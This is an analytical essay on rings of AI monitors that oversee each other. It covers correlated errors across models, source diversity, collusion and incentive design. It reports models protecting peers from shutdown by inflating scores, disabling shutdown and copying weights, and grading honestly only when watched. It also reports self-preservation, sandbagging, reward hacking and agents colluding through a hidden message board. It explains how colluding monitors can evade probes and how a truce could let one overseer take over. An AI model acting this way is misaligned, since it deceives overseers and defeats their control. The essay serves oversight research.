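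Many faults also show only on certain inputs. Suppose E misjudges one invoice in a hundred, all in an unusual format, and D reviews a random sample of 50 of E's verdicts. The sample has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such invoice. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, D would have to review about 300 verdicts, and would still have to recognise the mistake. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* points out that an attacker who chooses the input also chooses which monitors fail, from among those the attacker can fool. A ring that has passed every earlier test may therefore still have several members that fail on the same forged invoice.

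The model is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes a faulty unit may report anything, but a monitor that has accepted a forged invoice as real may still check its neighbour competently.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) correctly concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language-model agents, because the agents' outputs vary, their reasoning is hard to inspect and the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads. The impossibility results still hold, because a ring that can't distinguish one fault from two when sound monitors never make mistakes can't do so reliably when they do.

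*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists practical methods of diagnosis that rely on more than the agents' reports about one another. One method replays recorded runs and ranks agents and actions by how suspicious they look. The operator can start with the highest-ranked ones, but the ranking doesn't provide the certainty that is possible in theory.

### One trusted check from outside

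If people examine A thoroughly and find it sound, they can rely on its report on B. If A clears B, they can rely on B's report on C, and so on round the ring. The first monitor to be flagged is certainly faulty. Preparata and colleagues use this argument to locate a fault once they know one sound unit, and it works however many units are faulty. If the people find A faulty instead, they repair it and start from there.

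One outside check, combined with repairs, is enough to find every fault in the ring. In the earlier example, A clears B, B clears C and C flags D. The company repairs D, D then flags E, and the company repairs E. A ring of 100 that could cope with only 17 faults can now cope with any number, as long as sound monitors always report correctly.

If sound monitors sometimes make mistakes, a chain of their reports becomes less reliable the further it extends from the outside check. When each report is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that twenty in a row are right is only 36 per cent. If people check every fifth monitor instead, no monitor is more than four reports away from a trusted one, and the chance that all four are right is 81 per cent. A ring of sound but fallible monitors therefore needs several outside checks, spread evenly around it.

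An outside check can also test how well a monitor checks others. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* proposes that an auditor insert actions whose correct response is already known. In a ring, the company could add a few deliberately wrong verdicts to the sample of E's work that D reviews. If D clears them, the company has evidence, without relying on C, that D misses errors. The planted verdicts have to look like real ones, or D could pass the test and still miss E's actual mistakes.

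The outside checker could be another AI, but it shouldn't share the weaknesses of the monitors it checks. In the model from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), systems built on the same components all miss a fault together with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise each miss it independently with probability $q$. Adding more such auditors never lowers the chance that a fault escapes below $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 20 per cent and $q$ is 10 per cent, each system misses 28 per cent of faults. Adding one auditor that misses just as many, but independently, lowers the chance that a fault escapes to about 8 per cent.

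This advantage depends on how common shared mistakes are. If $\gamma$ is 1 per cent and $q$ is 30 per cent, one independent auditor leaves about 9 per cent of faults undetected, while five auditors built on the same components leave about 1 per cent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade an audit by who controls the auditor and by whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any criterion, so an outside checker with a completely different model would score badly if it read only E's own account of its work. To be a reliable starting point for the ring, the checker would need records that E could not have changed.

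## What happens when overseers share the same blind spots?

A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the monitors it checks, whether it is outside the ring or part of it. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10 per cent of bad payments. B judges a payment, A reviews B's verdict and C reviews A's review, so a bad payment goes through only if all three miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the ring misses 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of bad payments. If all three miss the same payments, the ring misses 10 per cent, as many as one monitor would miss on its own.

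All three monitors can miss the same payments without any of them being dishonest. The reports don't reveal the problem, because each monitor clears the next as it would in a healthy ring. The methods for locating a fault assume that a sound monitor recognises a faulty one, but it can't do so if it has the same blind spot. On the payments they all miss, all three members are faulty, and the ring can reliably identify only one faulty member.

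### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on the same multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. In another, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Sharing a developer or basic architecture raised agreement by 2 to 8 percentage points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An operator who bought both as monitors might have gained little from the second.

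In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

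Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent against 41. This may be because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as right.

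Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the correlation between the judges' mistakes into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

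Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the mistakes of two judges, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Three judges with that correlation would be worth 1.7, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Item difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall. Some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings that most people did not share, so the figures could overstate the problem for questions with a definite answer.

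Models share blind spots even in mathematics, where answers are definite. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. The exact ratio between the observed and predicted rates is uncertain because there were so few of these shared failures, but Chen also proved that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails together.

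Suppose three monitors in a ring each miss 10 per cent of faults, and any two of them both miss 1 per cent, as independent monitors would. The share of faults that all three miss could still be anywhere from zero to 1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if all three were fully independent. An operator who compares only neighbours in the ring would therefore not know how often every monitor misses the same fault.

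Voting doesn't solve the problem of shared blind spots. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

### Choosing a model from another family

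The usual advice is to have a model from a different family do the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps, using 15 open-weight models and five sets of true and false claims. If two checkers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

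$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The share of false claims that two models both accept is the overlap expected by chance plus the extra overlap due to correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent. With another way of reading the internal activity, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

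The formula shows what an operator could gain from each kind of change.

| First monitor misses | Second monitor misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 10.0% |

At the measured correlations, replacing one monitor with one from another family lowers the overlap from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Keeping the same family but halving one monitor's error rate lowers it to 2.9 per cent. A monitor from another family is therefore a poor choice if it is also clearly less accurate.

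Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Each checker judges a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two checkers accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The method exposed 30 to 78 per cent of the shared mistakes in the models' written answers. It can't expose the rest, because a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself.

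### Do AI auditors favour their own kind?

Models are lenient about what they have just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions such as code changes, either in the conversation where the model had produced them or in a new one. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own earlier work. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the models' ability to tell working code from broken code fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when they rated the code in the same response in which they wrote it. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A ring avoids most of this bias because each check happens in a new conversation.

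Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour models from their wider family. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge how well AI agents handled complaints. Every judge favoured agents from its own family, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. *GAUGE* (2026) compared two judges of customer-service-style tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 rated agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents on a seven-point scale. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

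Other studies found no clear favouritism. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), four judges scored the behaviour of models playing criminals in a simulation, and they were no more generous to models from their own provider than normal variation between judges would explain. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), judges decided whether an AI reviewer had found an error planted in a scientific paper, and they didn't favour reviewers from their own model family by enough to affect the results. Favouritism may matter more when a judge rates quality than when it checks a fact, though four studies are too few to establish that.

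A bias that all the models share may be a bigger problem than each model's preference for its own text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. On average, each model favoured its own text over other models' text by about 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. But all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time. The five models came from four developers, but if they had formed a ring of overseers, none would have corrected this bias in the others.

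### How reliably AI audits AI

Even a single AI auditor makes enough mistakes that it matters whether other auditors make the same ones. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on logs of AI agents at work. The logs came from a partly hand-labelled collection built by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5 per cent of innocent logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task. They caught about 80 per cent of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging was staged, so the 80 per cent figure is a weaker guide to real cases.

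A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is high when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 logs contain sandbagging. The auditor catches 800 and also flags 4,950 innocent logs, so about six flags in seven are false. A second auditor with the same error rates could review the flags. If its mistakes were independent of the first auditor's, only about 250 false alarms would remain, along with 640 real cases. If the two auditors made identical mistakes, the second would confirm every false alarm. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suited to settings where an operator must catch nearly every case.

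An auditor can also take on the mistakes of the agent it is auditing. When METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had to delegate much of the reading of about 1,300 long transcripts to AI. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models judge other models from their own company more leniently, but have not reported results.

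### Listing the monitors that can fail together

The theory of faulty units in the previous section limits only the number of failures. At most two of five monitors may fail, and they could be any two. Distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines at once, has a more detailed alternative called a *fail-prone system*, which is a list of the groups that may fail together.

Suppose A and B read a supplier's invoice, and C reads the company's own record of the supplier. A false invoice can fool A and B together, and a false company record can fool C, so the list is {A, B} and {C}. Approval from A and B isn't enough to justify a payment, because one false document could have led both to approve. Approval from A and C is enough, because no group on the list contains both.

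*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, by the independent researcher Luca Zanolini, uses two lists: groups of monitors that can wrongly approve a payment together, and groups that can wrongly refuse one together. A good rule for combining the monitors' decisions has to refuse a payment whenever all the monitors that approve it belong to one group on the first list. It also has to approve a correct payment even when every monitor in a group on the second list refuses it. No rule can do both if a group from the first list and a group from the second together include every monitor.

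In the example, if C wrongly refuses a correct payment, only A and B approve it. A false invoice that fools A and B would produce the same two approvals for a fraudulent payment. Adding a fourth monitor, D, that reads the supplier's web portal would solve the problem. A, B and D would then approve a correct payment even if C refused, and no single false document could fool all three.

### Twelve monitors and three sources

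Zanolini measured these groups with four small models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google. Pairing each model with each of three sources (the invoice, the company's record and the supplier's portal) made twelve monitors. Zanolini gave all twelve the same proposed payments, some correct and some fraudulent, under many different attacks. After a pilot, Zanolini wrote down predictions and the criteria for judging them, then tested them on 6,560 new cases.

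Whether a monitor wrongly approved a fraud depended on the source it read, and the model made little difference. An attack could reliably fool exactly three groups into approving a fraud: the four monitors that read the invoice, the four that read the company's record and the four that read the portal. In 99.9 per cent of the fraud cases, every monitor that wrongly approved had read the same source. In a further test that was not pre-registered, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave identical verdicts in all 1,020 comparisons, and each was wrong only when its own source was false.

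The rate of wrong refusals depended on the model. The groups contained eight to ten of the twelve monitors and included monitors from all three sources. All 38 attacks aimed at one or two of the models made Mistral's model refuse at least half of the correct payments. Of these attacks, 17 did the same to Alibaba's model, 9 to Meta's and none to Google's. Larger size did not reliably protect a model, since DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as easy to fool as Alibaba's much smaller model. None of the attacks developed against the small models fooled Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

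This difference makes counting votes a poor rule. One false source can produce four wrong approvals, so a counting rule has to require at least five approvals. But an attack that causes refusals may leave only two to four monitors approving a correct payment, which the counting rule then blocks. Zanolini's rule instead approves a payment if the approvers have read at least two different sources. In the pre-registered test, it blocked far fewer correct payments than the best counting rule, and both let through only 0.1 per cent of frauds.

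| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote (the best counting rule) | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33% |
| Simple majority | 57% |

The pre-registered worst-case test failed. Zanolini had predicted that no group of monitors wrongly approving payments and group wrongly refusing them would together include all twelve, but one attack made ten monitors refuse correct payments. The other two both read the invoice, so a false invoice could have made them approve a fraud. No rule for combining the twelve verdicts could tell these cases apart, because in both the same two monitors approve and the other ten refuse.

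Adding a rule engine as a thirteenth monitor fixed this. The engine is an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the company's record and can't be persuaded. Under the same attack, the remaining approvers were the two invoice readers and the rule engine, and together they had read two sources. With the engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6 per cent of correct payments, compared with 5.8 per cent for the best counting rule.

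A rule engine can still be wrong if the record it reads is false. Zanolini calculates that if an attacker could falsify one record and fool every language model into refusing, the company would need three rule engines on three independent records. The payments were invented and the main tests used small models, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. The finding about sources is likely more general, because a monitor that reads only a false record has little chance of detecting the error.

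### Counting the real members of a ring

A ring of three overseers may have fewer than three independent members in practice. If A and B run on the same base model, they act almost as one overseer for any fault that comes from the model. If all three read the same invoice, they act as one for any fault in it, whoever built them. Any two members of a ring of three are neighbors, so if two share a weakness, one of them is the other's only checker.

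In a larger fixed ring, the order can help. With two base models, an operator can alternate them round a ring of four so that no monitor checks another with the same base. A ring of five needs at least three base models for this, because with only two, somewhere in the ring two neighbours will share one. The same reasoning applies to sources, and an operator can vary both at once:

| Member | Base model | Source |
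|---|---|---|
| A | First | Invoice |
| B | Second | Company's record |
| C | Third | Supplier's portal |

If the invoice is false, A approves the payment. C, which checks A, finds a different account number on the portal and raises a flag. The person who reads the flag can't tell whether the invoice or the portal is false, but B's reading of the company's record helps settle the question. This works only if C checks A against the portal instead of rereading the invoice.

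In a replacement ring, competition does not remove a shared blind spot, because if A and B both miss the same kind of fault, neither gains seats from the other. Competition may also make the problem worse. If the company keeps replacing weaker monitors with more accurate ones, the findings of Kim and Goel suggest that the remaining monitors will have more of their mistakes in common, though they should make fewer overall.

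The evidence most clearly favours giving the monitors different sources. The next best-supported option is a different kind of checker, such as a rule engine, because it doesn't share the language models' weaknesses. Among language models, accuracy and resistance to manipulation seem to matter more than who developed them. When two models are equally good, it still helps to pick one from a different family, since this slightly lowers the correlation between the monitors' errors.

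Two sources are independent only if one error can't corrupt both. If a supplier's portal and an invoice take their account numbers from the same file, they count as one source. Some checks have only one source. A monitor judging whether an agent's e-mail is misleading may have nothing to read except the e-mail, in which case the operator has to rely on differences between the checkers.

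## What happens when overseers coordinate, and can they be given reason to check?

Overseers that use different models and sources are still of little use if they go easy on one another, because a checker can let through a fault that it is able to see. *Collusion* means that overseers coordinate to spare one another or to mislead the people they report to. They can do this without talking to each other, for example if A clears B every time.

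### When A spares B

Take the zero-sum ring in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and suppose that A stops acting against B. The other two contests continue as before. The terms for contests between A and B drop out of the replicator equation, which leaves

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -ac, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = bc, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = c(a-b)$$

A now only loses and B only wins. Their growth rates are $-c$ and $c$, which add up to zero, so the product $ab$ never changes. If each member starts with a third, $ab$ stays at 1/9. C's growth rate is $a-b$, which turns negative as soon as B overtakes A and stays negative, so C dies out. A and B then hold everything between them, with $a+b=1$ and $ab=1/9$. Their shares are the two solutions of $x^2 - x + 1/9 = 0$:

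$$x = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{5}/3}{2}$$

B ends with about 87 per cent and A with about 13. If one unit of time is a week, C falls to one copy in a thousand after about ten weeks.

B, the member that A spared, gains seats. A has given up its only way of winning seats and keeps losing them to C until C is gone. A and B's combined share rises from 67 to 100 per cent, but A's own share falls by 20 percentage points. An overseer trying to keep its seats would therefore have no reason to spare another unless someone repaid the favour.

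A temporary truce with B can let A take over. If A waits until C has disappeared and then starts acting against B again, no remaining member can stop it, because only C beat A. A's share would rise from 13 per cent to 99.9 per cent in about nine more weeks. An operator who had watched A lose more than half its share would hardly suspect that A was about to take over. A's plan fails if the operator restores C from stored weights.

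In a fixed ring, the favour A does for B is a clean record instead of extra seats. B can't return it directly, because B checks C, not A. A benefits only if B spares C and C spares A. Two monitors that check each other can trade favours directly, which is one reason to prefer a ring of three to mutual pairs. If all three members of a replacement ring spared one another, no seats would move, and the shares would look healthy even though nobody was checking anything. Members can also help each other without coordinating, as non-neighbours do in a ring of four.

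### Would advanced AIs collude?

Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers control the conditions that collusion depends on. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, meet repeatedly and can see what the others do, especially if it can succeed without all of them taking part. It is hardest among many different systems with conflicting objectives, restricted communication and no memory of earlier cases, when a single honest member can expose the rest. He adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems the second way. For example, applying a fixed model to one problem after another gives stable results and also keeps the model from building a relationship with anyone.

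A ring of three does badly by these criteria. It has few members, the same pairs meet repeatedly, and a fault in B stays hidden if A alone keeps quiet. Suppose a checker that sees a fault reports it 30 per cent of the time. If five such checkers see the fault and decide independently, at least one will report it 83 per cent of the time. But if the five are copies of one model, they may all decide the same way, and the figure could stay near 30 per cent.

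Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* They imagine a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children reward informers from a treasure chest. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if AIs with other goals helped people build a superintelligence that served humanity, they would lose their last chance at the resources they wanted. The AIs would therefore look hardest for a way to cooperate with one another when the work was almost finished.

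This argument assumes that the AIs want something people would deny them, that each expects the others to keep the bargain, and that together they are strong enough to take the chest. A monitor that reads invoices isn't that strong, since the company can switch it off. The example of A and B also shows that a joint gain isn't enough to make both cooperate, because A ends up worse off. More capable systems might find a way to compensate A, but they would have to trust one another. That trust seems easiest between copies of one model, since each can expect the other to decide as it does.

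Drexler's argument assumes that operators keep the systems different and separate. Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so buying from three companies provides less variety than it seems to. Separation can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the Hugging Face attack. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. These agents were workers rather than overseers, and all came from one developer, so the incident provides little evidence about how a varied group of overseers would behave.

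Drexler's view of variety has some direct support. A 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues, cited in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), found that using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents.

The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Drexler's case is stronger for monitors that only read and report to someone who can shut them down. He gives good reasons to think collusion is avoidable, but a company still has to take steps to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case for systems that could overpower the operator, because no reward the operator offered would be worth more than what those systems could take.

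### Do models protect other models?

The experiments closest to a ring of overseers have one AI agent grade another. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model scored 20 answers from a second agent. A company document said any agent scoring below a threshold would be shut down, and the researchers had chosen answers bad enough to fail. Nobody asked the grader to protect the other agent. It only read a record of their past dealings, such as 47 rounds of games in which the other agent had cooperated, behaved inconsistently or been uncooperative.

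All eight models protected the other agent by inflating scores, switching off the shutdown setting or copying the agent's weights to another server. They did this more often for cooperative agents, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but also did it for agents they recognised as uncooperative. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some graders appeared to mark accurately when they thought people were watching, then changed the scores when they thought nobody was.

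*Peer-preservation*, as Potter and colleagues call it, has been replicated, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs per condition, and found an effect in the same direction in most tasks. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

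The replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against the idea that AIs take one another's side against people. They may instead be reluctant to give scores that have severe consequences. Such leniency still makes them bad checkers, but it is easier to deal with than a conspiracy.

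Potter's team measured the effect of mentioning shutdown in the company's policy by subtracting the rate of inflated scores without the mention from the rate with it. The measured effect therefore depends on the grader knowing what a low score will lead to. As a remedy, a company could leave those consequences out of A's instructions when A reviews B, and could also remove B's name and any record of their past dealings. A might still work out the consequences in a replacement ring, where flagged copies regularly lose their seats.

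Knowing about a peer can also affect how a model judges itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make decisions about their own shutdown, with or without information about a peer. With that information, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent without it, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 83 per cent, compared with 2 per cent. Some models complied fully with the shutdown rules.

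### What warnings and fines change

A company might hope that its overseers will behave if it tells them that it is watching. The best evidence on this comes from AI sellers. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain

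$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a seller's average profit, $\pi^N$ is its profit under full competition and $\pi^M$ is its profit if the two sellers acted as a monopoly. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The sellers could not talk to each other, and their basic instructions were only to maximise profit.

| Added to the basic instructions | Profit gain |
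|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 |
| A warning that someone will monitor their behaviour | 0.28 |
| A warning that someone will monitor their thoughts | 0.44 |
| Both warnings | 0.28 |
| Fines set by a "Warden", another copy of the model | 0.39 |

Each figure averages 20 runs and has a margin of error between 0.14 and 0.23, so even the fall to 0.28 could be chance. When the sellers were told to avoid collusion, their profit gain fell to 0.19, but their average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, so customers were worse off. The larger GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, so the instructions may have confused the small model.

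Penalties seem to work better when they are part of the learning process. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error. When the learning rule penalized charging more than the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. A language model that reads about a fine in its prompt does not learn from it in the same way.

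Reading the sellers' reasoning didn't help detect collusion either. The researchers made the DeepSeek model more or less collusive by altering its internal activity, which moved the profit gain between 0.01 and 0.78. An AI judge that read the model's written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. The ratings of a panel of seven judges also had no reliable link to the sellers' behaviour. An overseer's written reasons for clearing its neighbour may be just as uninformative.

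### Looking for collusion inside the models

Another approach uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then tested the probes on a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and secretly signals to a partner through table talk.

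On the blackjack game, the best detection method for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random colluding game as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A Claude Sonnet model that read the conversations caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples from the committee discussions. According to Oxford Engineering, when the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusion.

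When nobody had told the agents to collude, the probes still detected some collusion, but less reliably. In one such test, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so someone reading the transcripts would have found almost no evidence of it.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, offer an explanation. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They ran 2,500 committee discussions, some with agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell colluders from refusers, scoring 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman's strongest new probe scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input.

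They also found that timing matters. A monitor that judges a committee after the vote can score 0.99 just by checking whether anyone voted for the colluders' option, but this check detects nothing before the vote. In 57 per cent of attempts, a monitor reading the public discussion before the vote would have found no colluder arguing for the option.

The decision to collude does seem to leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman let agents with identical instructions choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to detect their choices. It scored 0.73 without the instruction. A version of this probe caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest discussions.

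That may be too weak for overseers that rarely collude. If A and B collude on 100 of 100,000 cases, only about one alarm in 23 would be real. Rose and colleagues also report a test by Das and colleagues in which colluding agents learned that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked agents almost as well as before but caught far fewer colluders at a fixed alarm threshold. A company that buys monitors from three rival developers also may not get access to the monitors' internal activity.

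### Making it pay to check

If detecting collusion is difficult, the company can try to make honest checking the more rewarding choice. The relevant idea is the *correlated equilibrium*, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if each player does best by obeying as long as the others obey. In symbols, for every instruction $s_i$ that player $i$ may receive and every alternative $s_i'$,

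$$\sum_{s_{-i}} p(s_i, s_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i', s_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0$$

Here $s_{-i}$ stands for the other players' instructions, $p$ for the mediator's probabilities and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. A traffic light is the usual example. A driver who sees green knows that the crossing traffic has red, so it is best to drive on, and a driver who sees red has good reason to stop.

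Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, applies this idea to a monitor whose observations are private and take effort. If a worker never shirks, the monitor can report that all is well without looking, and a bonus for catching shirkers makes no difference because there are none to catch. In Rahman's solution, the mediator occasionally tells the worker in secret to shirk, and the monitor earns a reward for reporting it. The monitor doesn't know when this will happen, so it has to look to earn the reward.

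In a ring, the company can plant wrong verdicts in the sample of B's work that A reviews. This tests A's ability and can also give A a reason to check. If the company plants wrong verdicts in 2 per cent of cases and A catches every one it checks, a check earns $0.02R$ on average, where $R$ is the reward for a find. If A has to give up the equivalent of 1 unit of reward to make each check, checking is worthwhile only if $R$ is more than 50. If A catches only 80 per cent of the planted verdicts it checks, $R$ has to be more than 62.5.

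Planting fewer faults doesn't raise the average reward the company gives. At a fault rate of 0.2 per cent, the reward has to exceed 500, but the company gives it a tenth as often. If it can offer large enough rewards, the company can therefore get as close as it likes to a ring in which B makes no deliberate errors and A always checks. Rahman calls this *virtual enforcement*.

If the company only rewards A for flagging planted faults, A could flag every case without looking and collect all the rewards. The company therefore also needs a penalty for flagging cases where it planted nothing. Suppose the reward is 60, the penalty is 2, and 1 per cent of the remaining cases contain real faults.

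| What A does | Average earnings per case, no penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, and flags the faults it finds | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Flags everything without checking | 1.20 | −0.76 |
| Clears everything without checking | 0 | 0 |

The penalty also applies when A finds a real fault, since the company doesn't know about it in advance. This does little harm if A can't tell real faults from planted ones. About two thirds of the faults it finds are planted, so reporting one earns about 40 on average. B would have to offer A more than 40 to keep quiet, whereas without the scheme B might not have to offer anything.

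If A can recognise planted faults, it will report only those, because it loses 2 for each real fault it reports. Models sometimes notice that a test is artificial. In *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by Potter's team, agents discovered in 16 runs that a supposed file of model weights consisted almost entirely of zeros. In two of those runs, they also found the script that faked the file's size.

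It is also unclear what would count as a reward for an overseer. Points affect a language model only if they change its training or determine which models the company keeps. During training, the same arithmetic determines which habit the rewards strengthen. If a find earns 40 points and each check loses 1, training will favour a model that skips its checks. In a replacement ring, the company could reward overseers with seats, but it would then have to make the planted faults equally hard for every member to find, so that none had an unfair advantage.

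### Lessons from cartels

Governments have long dealt with rivals who secretly agree not to compete. Idowu and colleagues sort governments' countermeasures into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and look for AI counterparts. Several of these countermeasures apply to a ring of overseers.

| Measure among people | Counterpart in a ring | Main difficulty |
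|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | The first overseer to report a pact keeps its seats | Members may take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward |
| Fines and bans | An overseer that colludes loses seats or tools | The developer can release a slightly altered model under a new name |
| Sealed bids | Overseers give verdicts without seeing who made the work or what others said | They may recognise one another's style |
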